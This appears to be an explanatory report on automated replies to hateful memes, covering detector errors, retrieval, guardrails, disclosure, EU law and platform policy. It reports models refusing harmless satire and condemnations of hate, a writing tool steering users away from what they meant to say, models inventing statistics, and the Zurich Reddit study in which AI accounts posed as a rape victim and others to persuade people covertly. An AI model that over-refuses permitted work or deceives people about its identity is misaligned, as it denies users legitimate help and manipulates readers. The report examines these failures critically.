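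One remedy is to choose an argument that does not need the stereotype's wording. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023) splits a stereotype into a group, a quality and the link between them, such as "disabled people", "lazy" and "are". A reply can then give exceptions, explain what outside causes might have led people to the belief, or question whether generalising about the group makes sense. Outside causes suit the wheelchair meme best, because "The architect forgot the ramp" explains why the man is at the bottom of the stairs without mentioning laziness. A filter for rude language, like the toxicity check on PEST's interventions, would not catch "Disabled people aren't lazy", because it contains no rude words.

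### Invented facts and sources

A language model can invent a convincing statistic. It might answer the wheelchair meme with "A 2019 survey found that 80% of public buildings have no ramp", although no such survey exists. The false figure spreads if nobody checks it. If the poster looks for the survey and can't find it, they have an excuse to dismiss the whole reply, and bystanders may conclude that people who defend disabled people make things up.

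Readers can't be relied on to notice when a generated reply is wrong. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares an AI that argued for conspiracy theories with one that argued against them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as better (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said they contained more new information. The participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, which may explain some of the difference. But the ratings show that readers can find an argument good even when its conclusion is false.

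The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it writes. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* describes a collection of 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. For each hateful message, the system finds the three most similar paragraphs, summarises them and has a model write a reply of at most two sentences. Volunteers rated factuality from 1 to 3, and retrieval raised the scores of all four models tested, for example from 1.89 to 2.41 for GPT-4o mini.

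Retrieval reduces the risk that a reply will contain invented facts, but does not remove it. A classifier compared GPT-4o mini's replies with the documents found by the most successful search method. On average, it gave a 4% probability that a reply contradicted the documents, 31% that it supported them, and 65% that it did neither. The last category may be mostly harmless explanation, but it could also include invented facts, and the paper warns against using these figures as a measure of invention.

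The quality of the documents matters too. Of the 100 pieces of web evidence that Nath and colleagues checked for their system FIRE, 2 came from potentially unreliable sources. Even at that low rate, if each of the 8,000 deserved replies in the example used one piece of evidence, about 160 would rest on a potentially unreliable source.

Carefully chosen documents do not guarantee a usable reply either. For *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) wrote 108 hateful claims that contained or twisted facts, and matched each with a fact-checking article and reports from organisations that work against prejudice. GPT-4o mini answered each claim three times, using the article, the reports or both. Then 23 professional fact-checkers and staff of such organisations corrected the 324 replies.

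The experts left 40% of the replies unchanged. They edited the rest for style as well as accuracy, so not every edited reply was false. One claim cited Barack Obama in support of strict border checks. The model's reply said that Obama had indeed expressed concerns about immigration, but not when. Nothing in the reply was invented, but readers needed more context, so the expert added that the remark dated from 2005, when Obama was a senator. The expert also cut a closing sentence about immigrants' contributions because it did not belong in a fact-check.

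Replies based on both fact-checking articles and the organisations' reports worked best. After the experts corrected the replies, 37 people rated them on a five-step scale. Replies based on both scored 3.46 for correcting the facts, compared with 2.43 for those based only on the reports, and 2.91 for encouraging empathy, compared with 1.96 for those based only on the articles. But gathering the material took about five person-months, and correcting each reply took about eight minutes. At that rate, correcting the 8,000 replies would take more than 1,000 hours.

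Replies to many memes don't need outside facts. The wheelchair meme makes no statistical claim, and a reply about the stairs relies only on what everyone can see. FIRE similarly skips the web search for dehumanising and non-factual messages. The safest policy is probably to allow statistics only in reply to a factual claim, and only with a link that a program has checked against the text.

### Reclaimed words and jokes within a group

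Suppose a wheelchair user posts a photograph of themselves at the foot of a staircase with the caption "some people just don't make the effort". The picture and words could be the same as in the wheelchair meme, but this post mocks people who say such things. A system that uses only the picture and words must give both posts the same label, so it mislabels one of them. If it replies to both, it accuses the wheelchair user of mocking disabled people.

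Reclaimed slurs cause the same problem in text. These are insults that members of a group use among themselves, often affectionately. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) explains that LGBTQ+ people may use such words in mock insults to express solidarity, while detectors learn mostly from examples written by outsiders. The detector then treats the word itself as hateful.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of the 13 errors. Sometimes naming a group is enough to get a text flagged. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that, among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508. One of the wrongly flagged texts said that gay people are awesome and that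 the writer was glad to be gay, and an automatic system would have replied to it with counter-speech against homophobia.

Classifiers can also mistake opposition to hate for hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the quotations but still counted the quoted words against the posts. A platform using such a model could send automatic replies to people defending the target, or even to replies written by another automatic system.

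Researchers have proposed training and testing detectors on posts written by members of the group. Another approach, used in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), is to estimate from a tweet and the user's profile how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+, and to interpret the slur accordingly. On Italian and Spanish tweets, this system did about as well as a detector without this step. A platform using it would be guessing its users' sexual orientation, which is a serious intrusion, for no measured gain. Even knowing the author's group would not settle every case, because attitudes to reclaimed words vary within and between communities, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) emphasises.

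For now, it may be better to withhold public replies when whether a meme is hateful depends on a reclaimed word or on who posted it. A private question such as "Could people take this as a joke about disabled people?" would annoy a wheelchair user who posted the meme less than a public accusation would.

### Uneven errors across groups and languages

A model's error rates can differ between groups because the groups' test sentences are worded differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* controls for this by keeping each sentence fixed and changing only the group. The differences in wrongly flagged posts then shrank towards zero, because most of them came from reclaimed slurs and other wording that only some groups' test sentences contained. The differences in missed hate remained, so an automatic system could reply to an insult against one group but not to the same insult against another.

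Holding the sentence constant helps to find the cause, but users on a platform write different sentences. If Black or gay users post reclaimed words more often, they will get more undeserved replies even from a model that treats identical sentences the same way.

Detector performance also varies widely between languages and countries. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best detectors had a mean average precision of 23.1% in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Among the English-speaking countries, the scores were 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya. The low American score is surprising because English has the most training data. Across the twelve languages and countries, scores did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data, but they were higher where the targets of hate in academic datasets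 more closely matched the real targets (a correlation of 0.76).

This suggests that collecting examples of the hate that occurs in a country would help more than collecting more of the same data. But there are only twelve points, and Kenya's score depends on only 31 hateful tweets.

Differences in base rates add to the inequality. Hateful tweets made up 1.7% of the Indian sample and 0.2% of the Kenyan one. With the same assumed detector as before, there would be about 14 undeserved replies for each deserved one in India and about 125 in Kenya. A platform would need a higher threshold in Kenya to treat users there equally well.

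*AfriGuard* (2026) reports related failures in African languages, where safety filters refused harmless requests and missed harmful ones. Specialised filters did worse than general language models. As a remedy, the paper proposes a dataset in these languages, which the researchers used to train small, efficient filters.

Retrieval can make replies uneven across groups. The collection of UN and EU documents contains 8,053 on women, 1,738 on disabled people, 207 on Jews and 186 on LGBT+ people, so a system has much more to draw on for some groups than others. Cima and colleagues warn that generated replies may also differ with the recipient's politics, culture or language, although they did not measure this.

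The practical remedy is to measure errors separately for each group and language before the system posts anything, which can take a lot of data. Hate against disabled people was so rare in the Twitter samples that Tonneau and colleagues grouped it under "Other". A platform would need to collect such examples specifically to learn how well its detector handles memes like the wheelchair one.

### What guardrails do to replies

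Guardrails, the training or instructions meant to prevent a model from producing harmful output, can weaken its replies to hate. *Is Safer Better?* provides the main early evidence, from a 2024 experiment with Mistral 7B, an open model with little safety training. The model answered messages from a white supremacist forum with and without four sentences of instructions to be careful, respectful and positive.

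Seventeen volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5. Cogency, which covers the number and logic of the arguments, averaged 3.04 with the instructions and 3.38 without them (p = 0.017). Politeness ratings and an automatic safety score were almost the same either way. The instructions made the model denounce more and argue less, using phrases such as "we should strive to". For the wheelchair meme, the model might write "We should strive to respect everyone" with the instructions and "Effort won't get a wheelchair up a staircase" without them.

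The experiment used one small model and tested instructions instead of safety training, so it provides little evidence of how much today's guardrails matter. The same weakness appears in later work. Martone and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often wrote "it's important to recognize", and their experts often deleted the phrase. One remedy is to tell the model what to attack. With the safety instructions in place, asking Mistral to focus on the implied stereotype raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.27, close to the overall score without the safety instructions.

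A model can also fail to answer. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's o-series reasoning models out of their comparison because the company's servers blocked over 30% of requests containing hateful memes. In a later test on images with text, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), GPT-5 refused 261 items, or 22%. Some of these were satire or condemnations of hate, apparently refused because they contained hateful symbols. Most of the other models refused very few items, and newer models may behave differently.

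Published scores can leave out refusals. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* excludes them from its standard results, which is reasonable when there are few. But if a model refused 22% of the hateful memes in the base-rate example, the number of deserved replies would fall from 8,000 to about 6,200. A badly built system might also record each refusal as "harmless", or post the refusal itself under the meme.

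The paper's system reduced GPT-5's refusals to 77, so how a system phrases the request affects how often the model refuses. A platform could also send refused memes to a second model or to a person. Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to write stereotypes about Mexicans but wrote some about the French. That paper tests harmful requests rather than replies to hate, but similar gaps could leave some groups without replies defending them.

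### Replies that spread the meme

A reply can bring a hateful meme more viewers, because many platforms promote posts that get responses. Suppose that without a reply, 100 people would see the wheelchair meme and 20 would accept its message. If a good reply halves that share to 10% but the audience grows beyond 200, more than 20 people will accept the message.

How often this happens is unclear. In their Polish experiment, Podolak and colleagues found that engagement fell after automatic replies, and Gennaro and colleagues found fewer likes on tweets that received empathetic replies. Neither result shows whether the replies also changed how many people saw the tweets. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* tests replies as separate messages, so it can't show how they would affect engagement or exposure to hate in a real thread.

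There is some indirect evidence that platforms amplify hate. Tonneau and colleagues note that 0.7% of tweets were hateful, while two thirds of social media users in a survey said they often encountered hate speech. They suggest that recommendation systems may show hateful posts to more people than other posts. Another possible explanation for the gap is that users count offensive posts as hate, and those were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

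Replies can also bring more abuse on the people under attack. Many people in the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues answered counter-speech with more hostility. Such answers hurt disabled people reading the thread, though not the automatic account that replied. The argument may also hurt the man in the photograph if it makes people curious about who he is.

A platform can limit these effects because it knows which replies its system wrote. It could ignore those replies when choosing which posts to promote, and prevent users from answering them. The system should not repost the image, and it could ignore memes that almost nobody has seen. A private warning avoids the problem if the poster accepts it, because the meme then never appears. To test these measures, researchers would have to count views as well as likes, and compare memes that received a reply with similar ones that did not.

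## Disclosure, consent, human review and the law

A reply to the wheelchair meme could come from a disabled user, a charity, someone who had a program draft the text, or a bot the platform runs. Even if the words were identical, readers would give them different weight depending on the source, and a different person or organization would be responsible for any mistake.

### What counter-speakers want from AI

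For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten activists who had answered hate online for two to ten years, and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, nearly all of them American. They asked the 330 users who had seen hate speech why they had sometimes not responded to it.

| Reason for not replying | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A reply would have no impact | 73% |
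| People might get angry or send threats | 31% |
| Did not know what to say | 22% |
| Did not have enough time | 21% |
| Did not know how to say it | 17% |

A program that drafts replies helps with the last three reasons, which are the least common. It doesn't make a reply more likely to have an impact, and it protects people from threats only if it also posts the reply under another name, which some users asked for.

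Among ordinary users, 66% liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant facts, and they were generally more open to full automation than the activists. The activists mainly wanted to save effort. One spent up to two hours looking for posts worth answering. Some would welcome a program that finds hate speech, but they wanted to control everything after that.

Many activists regarded counter-speech as a moral duty and valued the company of others who did it, and a machine can't provide that sense of duty or company. One warned that a reply "loses all credibility" if people discover that a bot wrote it. Another compared automatic replies to online petitions, which became so common that people signed them and felt they had done their part. A survey participant liked the idea of an AI tool partly because it could be blamed if something went wrong, which is a good reason to name a responsible person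 in advance.

Mun and colleagues recommend that bots clearly disclose that they are not human. They leave open how much people should disclose when they write replies with AI help. Their survey provides little information about the groups that hate speech most often targets, since 83% of the participants were white and 85% were heterosexual.

### What support organisations want

For their review of counter-speech research, Dinkar and colleagues also held focus groups with five British organisations that work against online abuse of women. Before deciding whether to answer a post, the participants wanted to know how old it was, how many people had seen it, how many followers the author had and whether the author knew the target. Replying to an old post can draw new attention to it. Two of the organisations would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but a kinder tone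 with a young person who might be drifting towards extremism.

Systems that write interventions for memes don't receive these details, so they would give a teenager with forty followers the same answer to the wheelchair meme as an account with a million. Platforms already hold most of this information, so this may be one of the easier faults for them to fix. It would be harder for researchers, because the standard datasets of hateful messages and replies don't include it.

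In one focus group of young survivors of gender-based violence, everyone agreed that automatic replies should be clearly labelled as artificial. They also agreed that a bot should not have a female persona, because abusive readers would be more likely to dismiss it. Some favoured a male persona, which they thought those readers would be less likely to dismiss, while others wanted a neutral one. Another organisation worried that a bot could reinforce stereotypes about humourless feminists, and preferred a funny one.

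Some charities forbid their staff to engage with abusers. A platform that replied automatically on behalf of the people those charities support would override that choice. None of the five organisations specialises in disability, so the focus groups can't show whether wheelchair users would want automated replies defending them.

### Full automation or assisted writing

The arguments for full automation are scale, speed and safety. A program can answer thousands of memes within seconds, while the first readers are still looking at them. Counter-speech often draws hostile answers, as Gennaro and colleagues found, and automation spares people from receiving them. But automation also removes the person whose sincerity gives a reply much of its force, and it sends out mistakes as quickly as good replies.

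Assisted writing keeps a person in charge. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) presents a browser extension that requires users to enter their own ideas along with the hateful comment. They also choose a role (direct target, member of the group or ally), a style and a length. The extension offers three suggestions, which the user can edit and copy, but it never posts anything itself.

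Ten participants each answered three hateful messages without help, then answered the same messages with the tool. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average for empathy, politeness, relevance, specificity and persuasiveness, with the largest gain in empathy. But everyone wrote the assisted reply second, so practice with the same message may explain part of the gain. The average time per reply rose from 2.5 to 3.9 minutes, even though practice should have made them faster. At that pace, writing replies to the 8,000 memes that deserved one in the earlier example of a million memes would take more than 500 hours.

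The tool's instructions ranked its safeguards and default guidelines above the user's input. Some participants wanted to express anger or plain disagreement, and the tool steered them towards empathy. A wheelchair user might type "How dare you laugh at him?" and get back "I'm sure you didn't mean any harm," which is more polite but isn't what they wanted to say. A tool can avoid this by starting from the user's draft. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), an experiment on replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, includes a version with options to make a draft more substantial, clearer or more vivid while keeping its meaning.

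Professionals left 40% of machine drafts unchanged, but how often drafts need editing seems to depend partly on who checks them. In the study by Martone and colleagues, staff of anti-prejudice organisations changed 73% of the drafts written in their own style, while fact-checkers changed 45% of those written in theirs. The gap was similar on drafts that combined the two styles, at 68% and 44%.

Six evaluators then compared heavily edited replies with the machine's original drafts. They preferred the edited version in 68% of comparisons for following the guidelines, 64% for complete information and 63% for sounding natural. They preferred the machine's draft about a third of the time. The clearest benefit of editing may be catching occasional serious errors, which have little effect on average preferences.

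### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Automatic replies can also mislead people about who wrote them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay of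 at least ten minutes.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, post only | 17% |
| AI, post and personal details | 18% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments | 3% |

Profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added about one percentage point to the AI's success rate, well within the margin of error. The comparison with people is less reliable because the researchers left out the 583 of 1,061 posts that had been deleted. If authors tended to delete posts after unwelcome replies, the AI's reported success rates are too high. People on this forum also ask for counter-arguments, unlike the person who posts the wheelchair meme.

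The participants did not consent. The researchers told the forum's moderators afterwards that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A human check for harmful content therefore doesn't rule out deception unless the reviewers count a false identity as harm.

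Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 67% either referred to someone's identity or claimed one. That figure overstates the manipulation, because it includes ordinary mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists. The share that claimed an identity in the first person, 43%, is a better measure. Appeals to personal experience appeared in 65%, although a language model has no such experience. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't solve the problem, and propose audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Their concern is reasonable, since a comment labelled as AI-generated could still contain an invented statistic.

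The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed its recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team apologised, stopped using the data and decided not to publish. The harm to the forum may last longer. If readers come to suspect that any moving reply is machine-written, they will also be less likely to believe disabled people who answer the wheelchair meme themselves.

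Disclosure does not necessarily stop an AI from persuading people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a research chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This had shifted opinions by 0.034 SD after eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive chatbot conversation at the end shifted other participants' opinions by 0.36 SD.

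The covert version had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up, and never did for 40% of participants. A bot that replies to memes doesn't have this problem, since the meme supplies the subject. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that secret replies are harmless. It is fairly good evidence that people can be persuaded by something they know is a machine, but it did not test whether this holds for a single public reply to someone who never asked for a discussion.

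### Whether explanations help moderators

A platform could have people check flagged memes before the system replies. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations speed up this kind of work. Each of 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 in each of three formats:

- the post alone
- the post with the general rule that it supposedly broke
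- the post with the target and the hateful words highlighted and labelled

Moderators averaged 18.1 seconds per post. Highlighting saved 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general rule made no difference. Accuracy didn't change, even when the explanation was wrong. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the highlighted version, and 12% said they had ignored the general rules.

For the wheelchair meme, the labels "mocking" and "disability" resemble the general rule. A record of the target and its place in the image, as in *HarmTrace*, is closer to the highlighted version. But the experiment's explanations were based on human annotation and 80% of them were right, while the best *HarmTrace* model gets the full record right for only about half of harmful memes. Moderators could easily lose the time saved if they have to check whether the highlighting is correct.

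Human checks would remove many undeserved replies, but one check per meme is not enough. In the example of a million memes, the detector flags 206,000. At 18.1 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 1,040 hours, and highlighting would save 77 of those. If reviewers are right 90% of the time about both hateful and harmless memes, they would approve 7,200 deserved replies and 19,800 undeserved ones.

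A second reviewer would need to see only the 27,000 approved memes, which would take another 136 hours. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 6,480 deserved and 1,980 undeserved replies would remain. In practice, reviewers tend to misjudge the same memes, so the second check would help less.

### Duties under EU law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule it is based on, whether the platform used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. All but small platforms must also handle complaints, and can't decide them by automated means alone.

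A model's explanation could help a platform write these statements, but a wrong explanation would become the official reason. If a notice said the wheelchair meme was removed for insulting old people, the poster would have a good argument on appeal, even though the removal was justified.

The second law is the AI Act. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of how risky a system is. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that providers of systems designed to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* adds that Article 50 contains four duties, and one system can trigger several. A system that replies to memes and generates images for its replies might have to disclose that it is a machine and mark the images as artificial.

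Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes had no grace period. Montti's *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (2026) describes four ways publishers can qualify for an exemption from content labels. The Act itself exempts text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

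The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the wheelchair meme.

| Action | Statement of reasons | Disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removes or demotes the meme | Required, including any use of automation | Covered by the statement |
| A bot replies in public | Not required, because the meme stays up | Required unless obvious |
| A bot warns the poster privately | Not required if they can still post | Required unless obvious |
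| A person edits an AI draft and posts it | Not required | Probably not required |

The second row leaves a gap. People whose harmless memes are demoted have a right to reasons and an appeal, but these rules seem to give neither to people whom a bot wrongly accuses of hatred in public, although the accusation may hurt more. A platform could close the gap voluntarily by adding a link to each automatic reply that lets the poster dispute it and have a person review it.

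### What platforms do now

Meta has moved away from automatic action against most hateful posts. On 7 January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, which would most likely include the wheelchair meme, it would wait for someone to report a post before acting. Meta also said it had begun using language models as a second check on some posts before acting, and it reportedly shifted more moderation to AI in 2026.

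The same announcement loosened the rules on hateful conduct, which now allow, for example, claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Such claims could easily count as statements of inferiority under the 2020 definition used to label the Facebook memes. A detector trained on those labels would then flag memes that Meta now permits, so its benchmark score no longer measures how well it would enforce Meta's current rules.

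The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily. In a 2021 decision on a breast cancer awareness post that an automated system had removed, the Board had already called on Meta to tell users when automation was involved and to let them appeal to a person. Its 2024 paper on AI moderation argued that the benefits of newer models should extend beyond English-speaking countries. This would matter for counter-speech too, because a platform that replied well only in English would fail to defend most of the people targeted by hate worldwide.

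### Who chooses the categories

A detector's operator decides which groups it protects through training labels, written instructions or a database of examples, and can change the last two without retraining the model. The models' instructions in the AHA-Memes tests, for example, covered attacks on a "political/social group". If a government used that phrase, the same software could flag jokes about the ruling party and post replies defending it.

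A small change in the rules would make the harmless version of the wheelchair meme an offence. Its caption, "some buildings just don't make the effort", is a fair complaint about local government when it appears with a photograph of a town hall. If the rules banned insults to public institutions, an automatic reply could accuse a disabled campaigner of spreading hatred. Mun and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments could use counter-speech to suppress dissidents.

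Moderation systems have removed political satire by mistake. In 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a meme that mocked the Turkish government's position on the Armenian genocide. The meme repeated two hateful statements to ridicule them. In 2022 the Board ruled on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software automatically removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

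The company that made these errors had no obvious interest in protecting either government. A system that replied to posts instead of removing them could have accused each of those users of hatred in front of their friends. An operator that wanted to discourage criticism could do this deliberately and present it as protection from hate. Written exemptions for criticism of officials, governments and public institutions would help if people the operator doesn't control can see the categories, test the system on political memes and publish what they find.
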